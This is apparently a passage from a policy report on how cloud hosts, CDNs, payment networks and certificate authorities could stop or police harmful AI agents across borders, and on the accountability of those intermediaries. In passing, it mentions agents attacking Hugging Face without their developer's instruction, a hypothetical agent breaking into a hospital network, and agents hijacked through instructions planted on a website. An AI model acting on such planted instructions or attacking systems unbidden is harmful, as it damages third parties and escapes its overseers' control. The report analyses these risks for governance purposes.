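In May 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. The AP said Microsoft had blocked the account, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. *Life under sanctions* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped serving the court.

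Microsoft (2025) told the Danish press that it had been in touch with the International Criminal Court (ICC) throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never suspended its services to the court. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, Microsoft later told British MPs that the ICC itself had turned off the official's account, then apologised and asked Parliament to correct the record. Microsoft still says the court decided who had access.

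These statements are consistent if Microsoft took part in disconnecting Khan while the rest of the court kept its email. They don't show whether Microsoft would have cut him off if the court had refused.

The sanctions affected the everyday life of one of the court's judges, Nicolas Guillou of France. The United States listed him on 20 August 2025 because he had authorised an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister (Euronews, 2026). By his account, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal closed his accounts, and Expedia cancelled bookings even for hotels in France, according to heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA*. *ICC judge urges EU to block US sanctions* reports that his bank cancelled his Visa card because Visa is an American system. He lost these services in France because of an American order that no French court had approved.

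On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court itself and gave American businesses six months to end ties with it. *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026) reports that the sanctions cut the court off from dollars, financial services and technology companies. Microsoft has until now been able to distinguish between one official and the court as a whole, but from April 2027 that won't help unless Washington changes course or grants an exception. Three of the court's judges are suing the US government over the sanctions on them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

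Guillou has urged the EU to block the sanctions. It could do so through a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. EU law would then forbid a company to do what American law requires, a direct conflict of a kind that Google never faced in *Equustek*.

In 2018, after the United States restored sanctions on Iran, Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary ended its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli Iran. An EU regulation forbids European companies from complying with those sanctions. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that the regulation could make such a termination invalid, but that judges had to consider whether keeping the customer would cost the company too much. The Telekom group did about half its business in the United States, so it had a strong reason to follow American law whatever a German court decided.

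### One agent in four countries

Suppose a man in Brazil runs an agent that breaks into a hospital's network in Germany. The agent's program runs on a server in India that he rents from an Indian host, and it calls a model hosted by an American developer. All four countries probably have laws against this, but each government can use force only on its own territory. Elsewhere, it needs the help of another government, or of a company that has staff, money or customers to lose.

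| Country | What its authorities could order | Where the order would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (target) | The hospital to hand over its logs; German internet providers to block the server's address | The server keeps running and can get a new address, and the block may hit other customers of the host |
| India (cloud host) | The host to name its customer and switch off the server | The name may be false, and there may be copies on other hosts |
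| United States (model developer) | The developer to hand over account records and, with the right legal basis, cut off the account | The program can call another company's model |
| Brazil (operator) | The operator to stop; police to seize his equipment or arrest him | Nobody knows who he is yet, and the agent may keep running without him |

The German authorities have the strongest reason to act but start with only the address of an Indian server. If the Indian host does no business in Europe, the German authorities have to ask India for help. Such requests are slow. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that foreign requests for evidence held in the United States took about ten months on average.

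EU rules that took effect in August 2026 make it much faster to get data from companies that offer certain services in Europe, including hosting. A prosecutor in one EU country can order such a company to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, wherever it stores the data. Prosecutors can use these orders to identify the agent's operator, but not to make anyone shut the agent down. It is unclear whether the orders cover a company that only serves a model.

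If Germany demanded the agent's full conversations from the American developer, the demand could conflict with the US Stored Communications Act, which generally bars the companies it covers from giving the content of communications directly to a foreign government. The developer could raise this conflict under the EU rules, and a court would have to weigh it.

Countries can also disagree about what to do first. The hospital wants the server off, while Indian police may want to copy its memory first because a shutdown would destroy that evidence. A Brazilian court that believed the operator was innocent might order the developer to restore his account, much as Iceland's Supreme Court made Visa's partner reopen the account used for WikiLeaks donations.

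The fastest way to stop the agent may be for the American developer to suspend the account running it. The developer can do this under its own terms of service, without an order, within minutes if the hospital can help it find the account. If the developer refused, the Kill Switch Act would give US officials a clearer power to compel it. The AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but that would be a drastic response to one man's agent. If the operator ran an open-weight model on the Indian server instead, stopping the agent would depend on the host.

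### Hosts that ignore foreign orders

Some hosts advertise that they ignore complaints, and criminals pay extra for this "bulletproof hosting". In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian host that it accused of renting servers to ransomware gangs. In November it sanctioned Hypercore, a company registered in Britain, which it said Aeza was using to move its infrastructure out of reach of the first sanctions.

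A host may also have a lawful reason to ignore a foreign order. The Indian host in the example has no duty to obey a German prosecutor, and Indian privacy law might forbid it to hand over a customer's details without an Indian order. Other networks could refuse the host's traffic, as they did with McColo, but doing this to every host that followed its own country's law would cut off many innocent customers.

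### Domestic clouds and payment systems

Governments have responded to foreign control of infrastructure by trying to build their own. IO+'s *How U.S. sanctions are luring Europe into a digital trap* (2026) describes the sanctions on the International Criminal Court as a danger to European organisations in general. In October 2025 the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, which is provided by a company owned by the German state.

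As an intermediate solution, American companies keep European customers' data in Europe and have Europeans run the service. Amazon opened a separate cloud of this kind in Germany in January 2026. But the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, wherever the company stores it. Microsoft's legal director in France told French senators in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French approval.

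Russia's card system shows how well a domestic alternative can work. After sanctions disrupted some Russian banks' cards in 2014, Russia built its own payment processing system. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in March 2022, cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad but kept working at home.

This independence protects a country's residents from foreign pressure, whatever the reason for it. A European cloud and a European card network would have spared Guillou most of his trouble. They would also make it harder for American officials to stop a dangerous agent in Europe without European help. As countries build more of their own systems, shutting down an agent will depend more on governments agreeing to do it.

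### Models for cooperation

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty with around 80 member countries, is the most developed arrangement for cooperation between countries on cybercrime. Members agree to outlaw the same basic offences, such as breaking into computers, and to help one another collect evidence. Each member runs a 24-hour contact point and can ask another to have data preserved before anyone deletes it. A second protocol, opened for signature in 2022, lets investigators ask a company in another participating country directly for a customer's name.

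In the four-country example, Germany could use the treaty with Brazil and the United States but not with India, which has not joined. China and Russia have not joined either. A newer United Nations convention, which Russia first proposed, could include more countries, but human rights groups fear that governments would use it to demand help against critics.

The Budapest Convention also helps more with identification than with shutdown, because its purpose is to gather evidence for criminal cases. It requires members to outlaw only intentional break-ins to computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without anyone at OpenAI asking them to, so a similar accident might not count as a crime under the treaty, even if another country urgently wanted help.

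The web's certificate authorities work under private rules that can take effect in every country at once. A browser trusts a site's certificate only if it can trace it to an authority on a list that the browser's maker accepts. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla control the main lists and agree on common rules with the authorities. Under one rule, an authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of learning that someone has stolen the site's private key.

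In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued a false certificate for Google's sites, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within about a week of the discovery, without any government having to ask another for help. DigiNotar went bankrupt the same month.

Large CDNs and online stores could keep a list of trusted agent platforms, as browsers do for certificate authorities, and remove platforms that don't respond to reports of attacks. Agreeing on the rules would be harder than it is for certificates, because countries disagree about which uses of an agent are harmful, while everyone could see that a hacker's certificate for Google was false. A list run by American companies would also have to follow American sanctions.

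Countries can also leave such a system. In 2022, after sanctions stopped some Russian sites from renewing their certificates, Russia set up its own certificate authority. Chrome, Safari and Firefox don't trust it by default, so Russian officials advised people to use a Russian browser or install the authority's certificate themselves.

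## Who holds the intermediaries to account?

No court reviewed the browser makers' decision to stop trusting DigiNotar, and few people objected. Decisions to cut off websites have been far more controversial, and decisions about agents could be too.

### The objection to companies as judges

Governments used to punish people directly for speech they disliked. *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) describes a newer method, in which governments put pressure on the companies that speakers depend on, such as hosts, CDNs and payment networks. Balkin calls the result collateral censorship. These companies tend to block too much, because losing one customer costs them almost nothing, while a fine or a scandal could cost them a lot. The customer loses the service before any judge has looked at the case, often without a hearing or an explanation.

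Balkin concludes that hosts, CDNs and similar services should generally not discriminate by content or viewpoint. He compares payment networks to public accommodations, businesses such as hotels that have to serve everyone, but he would let the networks refuse customers who use them for illegal business. He warns that once such companies start blocking lawful speakers, governments will want to use the same systems.

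In Techdirt's *The Inexorable Push For Infrastructure Moderation* (2021), Zittrain explains why pressure on infrastructure companies to moderate content keeps growing. When large social networks remove more content, some users move to sites that remove less, and critics then turn to those sites' suppliers. He also sees that a "rights" view, which distrusts anyone with the power to sort good speech from bad, has given way to a "public health" view, which weighs each freedom against the harm it does. Finally, a company that runs an online service can intervene every day, whereas a maker of video recorders had no control over them once they left the factory.

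Zittrain takes the risk of misuse seriously. In 2021 the Russian government got Apple and Google to remove a voting app made by supporters of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. But powers don't always spread as critics fear. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names, makes registries accept a process for trademark disputes over names. Critics expected governments to extend this process to website content, but this mostly hasn't happened.

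After Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer in 2017, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told staff that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to do it, according to ITPro's *Cloudflare terminates service to Daily Stormer*. Prince argued against having this power in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, writing that courts and legislators, not companies, have the legitimacy to decide what to restrict. He also disclosed that the first requests to drop the site came from hackers who wanted Cloudflare out of the way so they could attack it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the decisions against the site set a dangerous precedent, as Morris (2017) reported.

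In August 2022, Prince and Starzak of Cloudflare wrote in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* that after the company dropped the Daily Stormer and 8chan, authoritarian governments tried far more often to get it to drop human rights groups, often quoting Cloudflare's own explanations. They gave no figures. They concluded that Cloudflare should not have the power to withdraw protection from a site because of what it publishes.

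Three days later Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a decision it made alone. In *Blocking Kiwifarms*, Prince said it did so because threats to people's lives were escalating faster than the police could respond, and because infrastructure companies had no emergency procedure for working with legal authorities.

### Refusing to act is also a choice

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, disputes that an infrastructure company can stay neutral. Its 2026 report *Keeping the Lights On* lists extremist sites that use Cloudflare. One is a forum for videos of real deaths, and ADL links the forum's users to at least six attacks that killed 12 people. Cloudflare says it mostly passes on content that other companies host, so complaints should go to the host. ADL replies that extremist sites often choose hosts that ignore complaints.

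ADL tested Cloudflare's reporting system by submitting these sites. ADL says it got no substantive answer to three reports, and that Cloudflare referred another to the hosting company. For two Islamic State propaganda sites, Cloudflare asked for more evidence, although both home pages prominently displayed the group's symbols. Cloudflare acted against a neo-Nazi publisher and then restored the publisher's service.

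The forum's connection to attacks does not show that dropping it would have prevented any of them, and Kiwi Farms recovered after losing Cloudflare. Cloudflare's handling of the reports is harder to defend. Its own policy bars sanctioned groups, so it needs to recognise one when somebody reports it.

Others want infrastructure companies to act, but rarely. Stratechery's *Moderation in Infrastructure* argues that the deeper a service lies in the internet's infrastructure, the more its owner should decide by legality alone. Goodman wants companies to act only on content they can judge with little context, such as a specific and credible call to violence, and to try milder measures first.

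This debate is mostly about speech, but much of the harm that agents do is not speech. A host can stop an agent that tries 10,000 passwords on a hospital's login page without judging anyone's views. Context still matters, because a security firm that the hospital hired to test its defences might send the same guesses, and an agent that copies thousands of court records might work for a data broker or a newspaper. Some agents also post political messages, and cutting them off raises all of Balkin's concerns.

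### Official pressure without a court order

In 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to close Backpage, a classified-ads site with an adult section. He had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. This time he wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official stationery, telling them to "cease and desist" from letting people buy ads on such sites with their cards. He cited the federal money-laundering law and asked each company to name a contact within a week. Within days both had stopped serving all of Backpage, including the ten sections besides the adult one.

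Sheriff Dart said he had only expressed an opinion. Posner (2015) disagreed, writing for a federal appeals court in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Thomas J. Dart*. Under the First Amendment, an official may try to persuade a company but may not use threats to suppress protected speech, even threats that someone else would have to carry out. Visa swore that it had not felt threatened, but one of its employees had written that the messages from the sheriff's office "could easily be taken for blackmail".

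Posner's figures illustrate Balkin's point about incentives. Backpage had revenue of $135 million in 2014, and the card companies kept only a small part of what its customers spent. Visa and Mastercard together had net revenue of more than $22 billion, so they had little reason to risk prosecution or bad publicity to keep its business.

The court barred Dart from threatening payment companies but did not order them to take Backpage back. Federal authorities had a legal route against the site, though it was slower than Dart's letter. In 2018 they seized Backpage, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiring to facilitate prostitution.

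The Supreme Court unanimously applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* in May 2024. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, told an insurer after a school shooting in 2018 that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent insurers and banks letters about the reputational risks of dealing with the NRA. The court held that an official cannot do "indirectly what she is barred from doing directly" (quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*).

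*Government Coercion of Private Speech* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) explains that the court was deciding only whether the NRA's allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. The court found that they would, and that an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. To tell persuasion from coercion, judges consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and any mention of consequences. The NRA still lost in 2025, when an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the suit because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

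Suppose an FBI officer sends a cloud host the logs of an attack on a hospital and asks whether the customer responsible has broken the host's terms. The officer is persuading the host, not coercing it, and attacking a hospital is not protected speech. But suppose a state attorney general dislikes an agent that publishes complaints about the police. If she tells the host that keeping the agent's operator as a customer might affect her investigation of the host's billing, she is probably violating the First Amendment, even if the threat is only implied.

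Operators would find this protection hard to use. It doesn't cover foreign governments, or companies acting on their own, and an operator may never learn that an official made a request. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the plaintiffs claimed that federal officials had pressured social media companies into removing posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing to sue, largely because they could not connect their injuries closely enough to the officials' actions. If infrastructure companies had to record informal requests and tell the customers concerned, those customers could prove such a connection more easily.

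### Companies that sell to both sides

A company's own commercial interests can also distort its decisions. Cloudflare sells protection from agents to websites, and it sells computing, remote browsers and payment tools to the agents' operators. Lee and Becker say its developer platform runs automations for thousands of operators. Cloudflare also decides which bots are verified. An operator who thinks a decision is unfair can't switch to another CDN, because each website chooses which CDN it uses.

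During its dispute with Cloudflare, Perplexity warned of a two-tier internet in which people's access would depend on whether infrastructure companies had approved their tools. Cloudflare replied that site owners make the final choice, which is true, but many owners never change the default settings.

Lee and Becker also propose a way to judge operators separately from the platforms they use. A platform would add a line to each request naming the operator behind it, so that a site could trust some of the platform's customers and not others. They acknowledge that this may not help people who can't risk being identifiable.

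Amazon has a more direct conflict of interest. It rents computers to agent developers, sells a firewall that can block agents, and owns the store from which it tried to exclude Perplexity's assistant. It also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and a feature called Buy for Me, whose agent places orders on other retailers' websites. In January 2026 some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products for Buy for Me without asking. Amazon's security concerns about Perplexity may be sincere, but Amazon would also gain if shoppers had to use its own assistant.

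Card networks are tempted to be too lenient. Visa vouches for agents to merchants and earns fees when those agents buy something, so it loses business each time it rejects an agent.

Competition authorities are examining some of these companies, mostly for reasons other than their role in enforcing rules on AI agents. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of the UK cloud market and recommended a further investigation of both. The European Commission opened its own cloud investigations into the two companies that November. The US Justice Department sued Visa in 2024, accusing it of monopolising debit card payments.

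The case closest to one about AI agents concerns WhatsApp. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered its owner, Meta, to suspend terms that would have kept rival AI chatbots off the service, where Meta offers its own chatbot. No authority appears to have opened a case about Cloudflare's treatment of agents.

### When one company's systems fail

Even a fair company can make a technical mistake that affects everyone who relies on it. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted thousands of companies for about 15 hours. Two copies of a program that updates network addresses interfered with each other and left the address of an important database in Virginia blank. Amazon fixed the address in about three hours, but services that depended on the database took much longer to recover. Snapchat, Roblox and several British banks had problems, and the outage tracker Downdetector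 received more than 17 million reports.

Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 began in the system that scores visitors as human or automated. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file the system uses, which put it over a built-in limit. The software crashed on Cloudflare's newer servers, and visitors saw error pages. The older servers gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites that blocked low scores turned away people as well as bots.

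The Cloudflare outage affected X and ChatGPT, among other services. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything was working after almost six. Many customers could not turn Cloudflare off during the outage because logging in to its dashboard relied on a bot check that had also failed. A separate failure on 5 December lasted 25 minutes and affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

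Agents depend on several such companies at once. Suppose a purchase needs a model developer, a cloud host, a CDN, an identity provider and a card network, and each works 99.9% of the time. If their failures are independent, all five are working about 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵). The agent could not buy anything for about 44 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours if it needed only one of them.

A compulsory check with a single verification service would add almost 9 hours of downtime a year. If the agent could use either of two such services, and they did not rely on the same cloud, both would be down at once for about half a minute a year.

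An airline would also have to decide what to do while its only verification service was down. If it let unverified agents in, attackers would have a reason to cause an outage. If it refused them, one company's mistake would stop every agent from booking.

### What governments may have to provide

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects private companies to build most of the systems that agents need. Developers have a reason to offer spending limits and undo functions, because people prefer agents they can control, and websites have a reason to distinguish useful agents from harmful ones.

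Companies have less reason to guard against failures that spread across the economy, because few customers choose an agent for that protection. In Chan's example, several businesses manage their inventory with agents from the same AI company, and an attacker hijacks all the agents by planting instructions on one supplier's website.

Companies could pool anonymised records to spot such failures early, and "circuit breakers" could temporarily restrict agents in an emergency. But competitors may not share enough information. Finance got similar protections only after disasters. US regulators standardised circuit breakers for stock markets after the 1987 crash, and the 2008 crisis led to a council that monitors risks to the whole financial system.

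Chan is more optimistic about security, because large technology companies have reputations to protect and tend to improve after incidents, though they may still spend too little on it. Neutrality is less certain, because a company could give its own agents higher rate limits or secretly exempt them from bot checks. Chan thinks it is too early to say whether this will happen and recommends that governments monitor it, for example by having consumer protection agencies test agents and the systems they use. An agency could send the same requests under different agents' identities and compare which ones are refused, but it would need the agents' developers to sign the requests.

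Chan thinks access to systems that check official IDs is the only gap that clearly requires government involvement. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to go further on monitoring, since pooled records might have revealed OpenAI's role sooner.

### Safeguards that already exist elsewhere

Domain names have one of the oldest systems of independent review. Since 1999, trademark owners who want to take over someone's domain name have been able to complain to an outside body. The holder is notified and has 20 days to reply before an independent panel decides. A holder who loses has ten business days to go to court before the registrar transfers the name. A case usually takes about two months, which is reasonable for a dispute over a name but too slow to stop an agent during an attack.

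English courts have shown how to protect bystanders when speed matters. In 2017 the High Court in London ordered internet providers to block servers that streamed Premier League football. The blocks applied only during matches, and the list of servers started over each week. Hosting companies were notified when one of their addresses was listed, and they or their customers could ask the court to change the order. Italy's Piracy Shield, by contrast, left its blocks in place long after matches ended.

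Goodman recommends the Manila Principles, which civil society groups drew up in 2015, as a guide for infrastructure companies. The principles call for a hearing before a company restricts a customer's content. If a prior hearing is impractical, the company should notify the customer and review its decision as soon as possible. The table compares this safeguard with others.

| Safeguard | Where it has been tried | Main weakness for agents |
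|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Amazon's cloud policy, Cloudflare's rules for verified bots | Vague terms, such as Amazon's "serious harm", leave the company free to decide |
| Notice before action | Amazon's repeated warnings to Parler | A hostile operator can use the time to move |
| Appeal to the company | Meta, where about 198,000 appeals over hate speech succeeded in late 2022 | The company judges its own decision |
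| Time limits | The English football orders | Someone has to renew blocks that are still needed |
| Independent review | Domain name panels, Meta's Oversight Board | It usually takes weeks or months |
| Transparency reports | Cloudflare since 2013, and now required by EU law | The company may leave out important categories |
| Several issuers of credentials | Website certificates | Operators can look for the least strict issuer |

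Transparency reports can leave out important information. ADL found that Cloudflare's reports omit most private complaints about sites it protects but does not host, although Cloudflare says complaints about such sites make up most of those it receives.

EU law makes some of these safeguards compulsory. Under the Digital Services Act, all but the smallest intermediaries must publish their rules and report on how they enforce them. Hosts must also give reasons when they suspend a customer over content. But Goodman points out that only online platforms must take part in outside dispute settlement. These duties concern the information that customers provide, so they may not apply when a host suspends an account over an agent's actions.

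When an agent is attacking someone, an intermediary has to act first and hear the operator afterwards. A short time limit on suspensions makes this much less risky. If a suspension lapsed after two days unless the intermediary renewed it with written reasons, a wrongly suspended travel start-up would lose a weekend's bookings but stay in business. A deliberate attacker would get the account back only if the intermediary failed to renew the suspension.

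Shared blacklists need time limits even more, because one company's mistake affects how all the others treat the person or business listed. Mastercard runs a list of merchants whose banks have dropped them, and other banks check it before they accept a new merchant. An entry stays for five years, and generally only the bank that made it can have it removed. A similar list of agent operators could keep a start-up out of most online stores for years because of one platform's error.

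When several companies issue credentials, the industry can punish one without cutting off its customers. In June 2024 Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large certificate authority, after years of compliance failures. Entrust's existing certificates kept working until they expired, and websites had several months to find another supplier. If a single company issued all agents' credentials, nobody could punish it this way without shutting out every agent.
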